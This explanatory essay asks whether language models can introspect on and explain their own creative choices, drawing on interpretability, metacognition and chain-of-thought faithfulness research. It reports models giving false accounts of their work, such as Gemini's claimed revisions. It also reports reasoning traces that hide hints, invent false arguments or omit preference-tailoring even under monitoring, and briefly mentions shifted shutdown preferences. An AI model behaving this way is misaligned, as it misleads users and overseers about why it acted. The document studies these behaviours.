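# Whether generative AI has metacognition and can explain its own creative choices

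## What is being asked when a model is asked to explain its work

Generative AI systems produce text, images or music on request. Those that produce text run on large language models, programs that have learned from a large body of human writing how to continue the text they receive. If someone asks a chatbot why a poem it wrote uses one word rather than another, it will nearly always answer. The answer tends to read like a poet's, such as that the word suited the mood or the line needed the rhyme.

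In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of the creative process behind it. The model produced six lines in rhyming couplets, followed by six steps running from brainstorming to revision. The steps included choosing a simple AABB rhyme scheme and reading the poem aloud several times, though the model had no means of reading aloud.

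Whether to believe such an account is really four questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

1. Is there a reason inside the system? Some state in the computation would have to have favoured the word, and an explanation would have to be able to name it. A rhyme word represented before the line began would do.
2. Can the system detect that state? A state can do its work without anything else in the system registering it, as the early stages of vision do in people.
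3. Does the answer depend on the state? If the inner process had been different and the poem the same, would the explanation have come out differently?
4. Does any of this make the system an agent, something with aims to which the choice of word belongs?

The couplets do rhyme, so something in the model's computation favoured rhyming line-ends. But the claim about the AABB scheme could be true without drawing on that computation, since a critic who had only the poem could have made the same claim. When the model writes its explanation, the finished poem is part of the text it is continuing, and people who explain rhyming poems very often mention the rhyme scheme.

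### How a language model writes a line

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they change with the text. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does, and they stay the same once training ends.

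Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. This running total is the residual stream. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe it as a communication channel: a layer reads from the stream, does a local computation and writes the result back, so what an early layer wrote can still be there for a late one.

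Layers also move information between positions through components called attention heads, which weight earlier positions by relevance and copy information from them to the current one. One well-understood arrangement, the induction head, handles repetition and can easily continue a refrain. If the text contained A followed by B, and A has just appeared again, the head finds the earlier A and copies B into the current stream as a candidate for the next token.

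After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the text so far is "Gentle giants, grey and", then "grand" might get 0.6, "great" 0.1, and thousands of other tokens much smaller probabilities (the numbers are invented). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software then adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the whole procedure for the next one.

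A model generates an explanation by the same procedure it used for the poem. When it writes "I chose a simple AABB rhyme scheme", attention can reach back to the vectors at the poem's positions. The explanation could therefore draw on the states that produced a line, but it is much easier for the model to work from the poem's wording. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and attention can reach that text too. Comșa and Shanahan accept that such a model might be accurately described as making adjustments, though the Gemini model they used was not of this kind.

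### When a vector represents something

A vector is a list of numbers, so researchers have to justify the claim that it represents a rhyme or anything else. They do this by showing that they can decode that information from the vector and that changing the vector changes what the model does.

To decode information from a model, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds, the activations probably contain that information. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may have learned to work out the property itself. They also caution that decoding information from a model does not show that the information affects the model's output.

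Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet probes recovered the full board position from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations so that the decoded board showed a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. These probes were fairly complex, so they might have computed the board position themselves rather than read it from the network. Nanda and colleagues then found that a simple linear probe is enough if the squares are coded as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Anyone looking for artistic reasons inside a network may likewise find that the model's variables are not the ones a person would think of.

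A common way of measuring use is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a prompt where it succeeds, say one about the Eiffel Tower where the right continuation is "Paris", and again on an altered prompt about the Colosseum, where "Paris" becomes unlikely. They copy one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and see how far the probability of "Paris" recovers:

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{altered}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{altered}}}$$

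Suppose the probability is 0.9 in the original run, 0.1 in the altered run and 0.7 after the patch. The patch restores 0.6 of the 0.8 drop, so the effect is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A value near 1 means this one activation is enough to carry the information.

Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had activations for candidate rhyme words at the end of a couplet's first line. When they swapped in a different word, the second line changed. So experiments can address whether there is a reason inside the system, at least for rhyme.

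None of this is self-knowledge yet. A metacognitive representation would be about one of the model's own states, for instance that a rhyme is already in place or that the next word is very uncertain, while a vector that stands for "grand" is about a word. Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board, but the experiments give no sign that it also represents the fact that it has one.

### Metacognition and introspection

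Much of the work on whether a system can detect its own states starts from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990). *Metamemory* divides cognition into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Metacognition consists of monitoring, in which the object-level informs the meta-level, and control, in which the meta-level changes what the object-level is doing. For example, a poet uses monitoring to judge a stanza weak and control to rewrite it.

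Monitoring can be inaccurate and still affect behaviour. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but then recalled only 49 per cent. Their judgement was badly wrong, yet they used it to decide when to stop studying. Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspective reports as data to be explained, much as an optics specialist studies the distortions of a telescope that an astronomer might simply trust. It seems right to treat a chatbot's account of its poem the same way.

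Metacognition may not require speech. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a study in which 20-month-olds turned to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was, well before children talk about their mental states. Some theorists would count this as metacognition only if the children judged that they were uncertain, while others accept a feeling of uncertainty that guides behaviour. On the stricter view, a model whose internal signals led it to replace a weak line would lack metacognition unless it also represented its own uncertainty.

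In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find that researchers often apply the term "metacognition" to any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which tracking a condition is metacognitive only when the result is available for evaluation or control. A confidence score that nothing can act on would not qualify. Van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence for control in language models to be even weaker than the evidence for monitoring. Monitoring is also harder to test in art, because researchers usually check whether confidence goes with correct answers, and a line of verse has no correct answer.

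Introspection concerns knowledge of one's own states, whether or not one uses that knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), most philosophers agree that the process must at least produce judgements about only one's own mind, and about states that are current or only just past. Many add further conditions, such as that the process is fairly direct or that it detects a state that already existed. A model that infers its rhyme scheme from the finished poem does not meet the minimum, because the same method works on anyone's poem.

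Others deliberately require less. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, wanted a definition that could cover animals, machines and aliens. They require only that a system represent its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to regulate its behaviour, and they allow it to do so by applying to itself the methods it uses to interpret others. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They allow that process to pass through the model's own visible output. Anyone who requires privileged access, meaning a way of knowing that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks, would not allow this. All these accounts require a system to come to know its own current internal states by a process that depends on those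 states.

A self-explanation requires more than introspection because it has to state *why* the system produced what it did. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson found that shoppers who had picked a pair of stockings were unaware that its position in the display had influenced them, and denied it when someone suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson still thought that people know their own attitudes and sensations very well. A model could likewise detect a rhyme word among its activations but be wrong about whether the rhyme determined the line. Psychologists use the term confabulation for a sincere-sounding account of one's reasons that does not draw on the process it describes.

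### Where a model's talk about itself comes from

A model's training, which comes before any particular poem, shapes how it explains its work. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token in a vast amount of human text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this requires modelling people, because continuing a story about two rivals for a job means keeping track of what each of them wants. In post-training, developers reinforce the answers they would like from a chat assistant. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and that users are in effect talking to that character. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains some odd behaviour. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology".

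Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, measured the effect of post-training with a 48-item questionnaire. They gave it to 206 models with publicly available weights, and for 67 of these they could compare the same model before and after post-training. Agreement with items about warmth, absorption and meaning ("even little things can make me happy") rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with items about distress and loss of control changed by only 0.04 on average, but it rose by about 0.4 for some developers' models and fell by about 0.4 for others. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter least inclined to claim such states scored 0.19 on distress items when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a person. These models could express distress but mostly did not when answering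 as themselves. The results suggest that much of the warmth in a model's explanation of its poem comes from the developer, but the questionnaire does not cover particular outputs, so it cannot show that such an explanation is false.

Small changes in a prompt can also change how a model describes itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that a formatting instruction with no hint about consciousness reversed a third of a model's verdicts on whether it was conscious. The essay observes that an actor playing Hamlet will say onstage that she is Danish and offstage that she is not, whereas a language model has no offstage. Still, self-descriptions that come from training may have wider effects. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which training models to claim consciousness also changed their preferences about shutdown, memory and monitoring.

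### Intention, agency and consciousness

An intention, in the sense that matters for art, is a state that represents a goal and guides behaviour towards it. Philosophers commonly list intentions among the things people can introspect. If a model represents a rhyme word early and that representation shapes the words leading up to it, the representation meets part of this definition, but how much more an intention needs is disputed. "Agent" is also hard to define. Van Duijn and colleagues use it for any system that acts, observes the effects and adapts, which can include a program that writes and debugs code. A creative agent must also produce work that shows its own creativity, and be able to take credit for the choices in that work.

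Consciousness is a separate question. A system is conscious, in the usual philosophical sense, if there is something it is like to be that system. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that metacognition could in principle exist without consciousness, and Comșa and Shanahan write "internal states" instead of "mental states" to avoid assuming it. Researchers can investigate whether an explanation causally depends on the state it describes without first deciding whether the model feels anything.

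One view is that a model's account of its creative process imitates the accounts human artists give, which is how Comșa and Shanahan interpret the elephant poem example. Another is that models have a limited form of introspection. The best-known evidence for this comes from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who injected "thoughts" into models' networks and found that the models could sometimes describe them, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubt that models have privileged access to themselves. Some writers reply that human artists are also unreliable about their reasons. On creativity, defenders of the intentional agency condition hold that only something acting on goals it represents and desires can be creative, while their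 opponents deny that creativity requires intention. Marks and colleagues are readier to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant character than to the network that produces it.

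## The case that self-explanations imitate human artists

Gemini's account of its elephant poem is short enough to check claim by claim. Comșa and Shanahan print it in full. In six steps, the model wrote that it had:

1. brainstormed elephants' size, colour, trunk and social life, and jotted down phrases such as "gentle giants" and "wrinkled hide";
2. pictured a family of elephants on the savanna, which led to two of the lines;
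3. put in the trumpeting because the sound is distinctive;
4. felt that elephants stood for wisdom and strength, and worked that theme into two lines;
5. chosen an AABB rhyme scheme for flow, and kept the poem short;
6. read the poem aloud several times, adjusting the wording and rhythm until it felt right.

The brainstorm looks odd because all four phrases that Gemini supposedly jotted down are in the finished poem, whereas a poet's notes usually include phrases that the poet didn't use. In the steps on imagery, sound and theme, Gemini also takes finished lines and gives a motive for each. It could have written these steps, like its claim about the rhyme scheme, from the poem alone.

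The last step is false, because Gemini cannot read aloud and had no draft to adjust. Gemini 1.5 Pro did no reasoning in text before it answered. It produced the poem first, one token at a time, and could not go back to change a word.

Comșa and Shanahan consider a charitable reading of Gemini's account. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could correspond to activations that represent features of elephants, and choosing a rhyme scheme could correspond to the first couplet's rhyme making more couplets likely. But they argue that such a loose match would at best make the account accurate, and that introspection also requires the internal state to cause the report. They think it much more likely that Gemini had learned from its training data what writers' accounts of their work look like, and produced another one as a form of role play. They do accept a second case as introspection,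 in which a model inferred its temperature setting from its own text.

The paper's appendix has two more samples from an older model, Gemini 1.0. In one, the model again wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times and made small changes until it felt right. In the other, it wrote that it had replaced "grand" with "massive", though the poem still has "grand", and "massive" would have spoiled the rhyme with "stand". The repetition is weaker evidence than it might seem, since the poems are also near-copies of each other, and all three open with the same two lines apart from the spelling of "grey". The false claims about revision are better evidence, because a model following the usual shape of such accounts would be expected to make them.

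Still, Comșa and Shanahan judged which explanation of the text was more plausible without looking inside Gemini. Part of their reasoning was that a language model probably lacks the intentional processes that the six steps suggest. Researchers found candidate rhyme words inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which weakens that part of the argument. "I chose the rhyme first" might be a fair description of how some models write, even if they produce the sentence by imitating poets.

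### Exoplanations

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the stronger claim that such accounts can only be imitation. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the model produces the explanation by running the same program again. An explanation of how it arrived at the output would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations involved. If the model cannot access any of these while writing the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them, even inaccurately.

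Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are about and give no more insight into how it was produced than the output itself does. He thinks even "rationalisation" is too generous, since it implies that the model reflected on something. The argument also holds when a single prompt asks for both the poem and the explanation. The request for an explanation may well change the poem, because the model attends to the whole prompt as it writes, but the explanation is no better grounded.

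His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. To check, they had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was and that they could find it in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. This answer came from the same process as the citations, so it added confidence but was not evidence that the case existed.

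Sarkar also points out that people rarely explain themselves in mechanical terms. A poet who says she needed a rhyme for "hand" has given a good explanation if that need really influenced her choice, even though she hasn't described her neurons. By the same standard, a model's explanation would be good if the need for a rhyme was represented in the network and affected the line and then the explanation. The model would not have to name any weights or activations.

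Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make a softer version of the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They think it unlikely, rather than impossible, that self-explanations come from genuine introspection. They add that asking for an explanation can change the decision being explained, and that a model can explain the same thing differently from one run to the next. Anyone asking a model why it wrote a line should therefore probably ask more than once, and be wary if the reasons keep changing.

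### What is still there when the model explains

Sarkar's argument depends on its conditional premise. The model produces the explanation E in another run, but that run has access to some of what went into the output O. When a model explains a poem in the same conversation, it has the text of the poem, any reasoning it wrote beforehand, and the activations at every earlier position.

Attention is what makes the activations available. An attention head working at position $t$ copies in a weighted sum of information from position $t$ and the positions before it:

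$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, W h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ entering that layer, $W$ determines which part of it is copied, and the weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ add up to 1. Let $t$ be a position in the explanation and $i$ the position of "and" in "Gentle giants, grey and grand". The model chose "grand" using its activations at "and". If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is large, those activations feed directly into the explanation.

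They are also the same activations as before. Attention in these models doesn't use later text, so $h_i$ depends only on the text up to position $i$, and adding an explanation after the poem doesn't change the poem's activations. The software usually stores what attention needs from each position instead of computing it again. The activations don't carry over if the conversation has grown too long for the model to take in, or if someone pastes the poem into a new conversation.

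Some information about how the model chose a word is lost by the time it explains the choice. An attention head in layer 20 can read only what the first 19 layers wrote at earlier positions. Anything the model computed in its last few layers while choosing a word is therefore available only to the last few layers during the explanation, with little computation left to turn it into a sentence. No layer can read the final vector, which the model converts into probabilities, because no layer comes after it. The random draw is not in the activations either, and only the token it produced remains.

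When models write verse, an earlier internal state can shape a later word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced how larger models complete a rhyming couplet. About halfway through the second line, internal features that mark the approaching end of a line become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line and carry forward information about its rhyme sound.

That finding is about writing verse, and the same thing need not happen when the model writes about the verse. Training does little to encourage it. During pre-training a model learns to predict what people wrote about their poems, which it can usually do well enough from a poem's wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that developers then optimise models for coherent and helpful answers. A person rating an explanation can see whether it fits the poem but not whether it fits the activations. The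 imitation view therefore survives the objection as a claim about what models do with the information they have, though it no longer follows from how they are built.

One way to test whether self-explanations are imitation is to keep the poem the same and change the state behind it. Comșa and Shanahan describe a similar case, in which one model takes over another's conversation and carries on as if the earlier turns were its own. A model in that position could explain a line it never wrote. If its explanations were as specific and confident as those it gives for its own lines, that would support the imitation view.

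### Models that draft before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought. There they can draft a poem, criticise it and write another version. If such a model says it changed the second line because the metre was clumsy, anyone who has the trace can check it for two versions of that line. The reason for the change is harder to confirm. The trace might contain a complaint about the metre, or the new line might appear without explanation.

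In practice, several companies show users only a summary of the trace. If the software removes the trace before the user's next question, the model has to explain the poem without it. The activations at the poem's positions will then differ from the ones that produced the poem, because the text before the poem has changed.

A model that can revise its work may also not do so. *R2-Write* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the kinds of thinking in traces from two families of open models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. On maths problems the models checked their answers and backtracked, which helped them get the answers right. On writing tasks they mostly set subgoals and rarely checked or backtracked. So one of these models could now revise a story several times, but if it says it did, the claim may well be untrue.

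Traces do record other creative work. *CREATE* (2026) gave open models associative tasks, which involve finding connections between two things. In the traces, the models set goals, went through the known properties of one of the two things, worked from both ends towards the middle, and outlined a solution before filling in the details. They also kept returning to the same ideas, which made the search less effective. This process is much messier than the six steps in Gemini's account and closer to what one would expect of a real search.

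A reasoning trace can also be an imitation. *COIG-Writer* (2025), a collection of Chinese creative writing for training models, pairs each text with a thought process. Annotators worked backwards from the finished text, reconstructing a prompt that could have led to it and then writing a hypothetical series of creative decisions. Each thought process was checked for coherence and for fit with the text, but not against what the author had thought. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) had a model do similar work. The model was given a finished piece and told to write the thinking that would come before it, including a rough draft and a critique that would make the given text a likely result. It was told twice, in capitals, not to use the past tense, so that the thinking would read as if the piece did not yet exist.

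A model trained on such material learns what planning looks like from people and programs that already knew the ending. But when that model writes a new story, it writes the trace first. Whether the finished text depends on the trace matters more than whether the trace began as imitation. A model that writes a draft because drafts usually appear at that point has still drafted the story if the finished version is based on that draft.

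A model's written reasoning sometimes has little effect on its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cites studies in which many of the tokens in a reasoning trace contribute little to the answer and may be explanation written after the model has effectively decided. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps affect the answers of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. When the prompt contained a cue pointing to one answer, the model gave that answer 95 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent without the cue. With the cue, usually no step in the trace made a real difference, though the model still wrote reasoning that looked normal.

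### What traces leave out

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the factors that actually produced the output. They often test this by planting a factor themselves. In April 2025, Anthropic published a test in which two reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint about the answer. Some hints were remarks that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and others were made-up metadata containing the answer. Others were messages saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer. When a model had used a hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint.

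Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning in hard maths and coding problems raised the rate at first, but it then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

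In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most test settings their traces disclosed it less than 2 per cent of the time. The traces often contained an invented argument for the wrong answer instead. This result comes closest to confabulation, because the trace gave a false reason as well as omitting the true one.

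Later results are more favourable, although they depend heavily on the counting method. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. A cruder keyword count compared the traces with the final answers. The table gives figures for eight of the models.

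| Model | Trace acknowledges hint (Claude as judge) | Hint keywords in trace | Hint keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
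| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

R1's 74.8 per cent is nearly double Anthropic's figure for nominally the same model. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model, because different methods of classifying the same traces give different rates. The difference can be large. When the hint was that a professor favoured an answer, Claude judged that 53.9 per cent of the affected traces acknowledged it, while a method that began with keyword matching gave 97.3 per cent. Much of the gap presumably comes from traces that mention the professor but don't give the professor's view as the reason for the answer.

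The gap between trace and answer bears more directly on self-explanation, because the answer is the part users normally read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4 per cent of them, and in neither trace nor answer in 11.8 per cent. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, since the prompt in *Lie to Me* called only for a choice of one option, and a short answer has no obvious place to mention the hint. Still, a model can write the relevant fact in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer.

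Researchers disagree about whether leaving something out makes an explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the planted-hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A trace reduces a computation spread across a whole network to a line of prose, so it will always omit something. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The evaluation organisation METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, similarly suggests treating a trace more as a scratchpad for planning and memory than as an account of the model's reasoning. This seems right for drafts, since a poet's notebook is good evidence of which lines she tried but poor evidence of whose poems she had been reading that week.

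Influences of that second kind are probably common in creative work, and models seem to be worse at recording them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, such as their politics or whether they were an expert. Sometimes a summary stated the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. The researchers then looked for cases where the answer followed the preference but the trace never recorded a decision to tailor it. The rate of such cases is

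$$\text{unrecorded} = F\,(1 - V)$$

where $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ is the share of those whose trace records the decision. If half of the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those have a record of it, the unrecorded rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent (invented figures).

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference than when they read it in a summary. They also recorded it less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this second gap. A model that infers a client's taste from old emails and writes a brochure to match may leave no sign of this in its trace. However, $V$ measures whether a decision appears in the trace, and Gema and colleagues did not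 test whether the trace caused the answer.

### Diagnosing a mistake

A model's account of its own error can sound especially honest. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used a task that depends on judging style to test how far such accounts can be trusted. Three students had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. The 17-year-old wrote formally and with many hedges, while the 45-year-old joked about ice hockey tickets. Six models had to match the three answers to the writers' ages and genders and state their confidence. Random matching would be right a third of the time. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model why it had chosen as it did.

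| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The accuracy and confidence figures come from the version of the task that gave no information about where the answers came from. In that version, DeepSeek V4 assigned the teenager's answer to an adult 90 per cent of the time. It was the least accurate model and the most confident. Afterwards, it brought up stereotyping far more readily than the other models did, and wrote, for example, that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as adolescent. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking the user. Lee concludes that after-the-fact explanations are better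 understood as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement.

DeepSeek's diagnosis of stereotyping may still have been correct, since the model did seem to treat formal writing as a sign of age. But it did not need access to its own processing to reach that diagnosis. By then it had the three texts, its wrong guesses and the true ages, and an outsider with the same information would probably have said the same.

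The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative because the two models were about equally inaccurate and made the same sort of mistake, yet stereotyping was mentioned in 68 of one model's explanations and 2 of the other's. This seems to be a difference in how the models word their explanations, which post-training could easily produce. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones mentioned stereotyping more often, so the most biased models don't generally mention it the most.

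The study is small, with three texts on one topic. Lee's count of a word stem does not distinguish self-blame from other uses of the word, and the study had no human comparison group. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek had no chance to apply what it had said about itself. Lee proposes giving a model the texts again in the same session, in a new order, to see whether naming the bias changes its next guess.

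## The case that models have a limited form of introspection

Conversation alone can rarely show whether a model's account of itself, such as DeepSeek's diagnosis of stereotyping, draws on an internal state or only imitates accounts that do, because both can use exactly the same words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead changed a known state inside the model and found that the model's report sometimes changed with it.

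Lindsey concludes that models have a limited, "functional" form of introspective awareness. On this view, a system has introspective awareness if it gets information about its own states and can use it. The capacity comes in degrees, and a system can have it for some states and not others. Researchers can test for it without settling whether the model is conscious, which depends partly on the theory of consciousness. Higher-order theories treat representations of one's own mental states as necessary for consciousness, while theories that require a biological brain may treat introspection as irrelevant.

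### A broad definition

The functional view fits well with Kammerer and Frankish's broad definition of introspection, which requires only that a system represent its own current mental states in a way it can use to regulate its behaviour. They add that the system need not represent these states *as* mental states. For instance, a model with no concept of a plan might still have an internal signal that tracks a clash between its plan and its text, and this could count as introspection if the model could use the signal to decide what to write next. A scientist who studies her own brain scans doesn't meet the definition, because with current technology the scans can't usually guide what she is doing at the time.

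Kammerer and Frankish also describe several ways forms of introspection could differ, including how directly the system gets its information. A mercury thermometer responds to the temperature around it, while a weather app shows the temperature after a long chain of measurement and transmission. A model that reads its own poem and infers what it was aiming for is more like the app, while a model whose attention picks up the stored representation of a rhyme is closer to the thermometer.

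Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, argues that this definition is too general to mark out a research programme. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) is more favourable, but points out that researchers need measures that separate introspective capacity from response bias, because a system that always claims to notice something will be right whenever there is something to notice.

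### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey uses a narrower definition, under which a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria.

1. Accuracy: the description has to be true. Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud fails here, and so do models' mistaken accounts of how they did a calculation.
2. Grounding: the description has to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it learned to write this in training and has not inspected its own architecture.
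3. Internality: the influence of the state on the description must not pass through the model's own output. If someone makes a model obsessed with a concept, the model may recognise the obsession after a few sentences, but so could anyone else reading them.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model has to register the state internally before or while describing it. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it is driven to write "love", and asks what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then give in to the pull towards "love". The sentence would be true, but the model would have had no recognition of its state until it finished writing it.

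The third criterion rules out Comșa and Shanahan's temperature case, which Kammerer and Frankish's definition might let in.

The fourth is the hardest to test, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that models meet it. The experiments test it indirectly, by asking questions that a model could not answer from the state alone. An impulse to write "bread" is enough to produce an answer to "What are you thinking about?", but not a "yes" to "Do you notice an unexpected thought?", so something else in the model has to register that the impulse is there, or at least that it is unusual.

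### How concept injection works

The method, concept injection, begins by finding the pattern of activations that goes with a concept. To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. He did the same with many other words in place of "bread" and subtracted the average:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_\ell(\text{bread}) - \operatorname{mean}_w\, h_\ell(w)$$

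Subtracting the average removes what all the prompts have in common, such as a request for information. If the activations had only three numbers, and were (2, 5, 1) for bread and (2, 1, 1) on average, the concept vector would be (0, 4, 0).

In a separate conversation, the software then adds this vector to the residual stream at the same layer while the model is running:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

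The number $\alpha$ is the injection strength. At strength 2, the injection adds (0, 8, 0) at every position where it is active. The conversation does not mention bread.

In the first experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply. Control trials used the same prompt with no injection. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, with 50 randomly chosen words.

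Another Claude model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters for the internality criterion because a model that has already written "amphitheatres" for no reason can infer from its own output that something is wrong. This happened in one trial, where the model denied any injected thought, brought up amphitheatres in the next sentence, and then corrected itself.

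### Noticing an injected concept

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. None of the nine models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials.

| Check | Question it addresses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same injections during unrelated questions whose usual answer is "no" | Do the vectors simply push the model towards "yes"? | No increase in "yes" answers |
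| Prompt that invites the model to name any concept if it detects nothing | Does the model claim a detection only to get a chance to mention the word? | 18% detection over 50 trials |
| Random vectors, as large as a concept vector at strength 8 | Would any disturbance do? | Detection in 9 of 100 trials |

When Lindsey injected the concept "poetry", the model said it might be noticing an injected thought about language or perhaps poetry, and mentioned the rhythm and texture of words. It added that it wasn't sure whether the thought was injected or came from its own heightened attention. Only the detection and the name of the concept have any experimental support. Lindsey warns that the rest, including descriptions of how a thought feels, may be invented.

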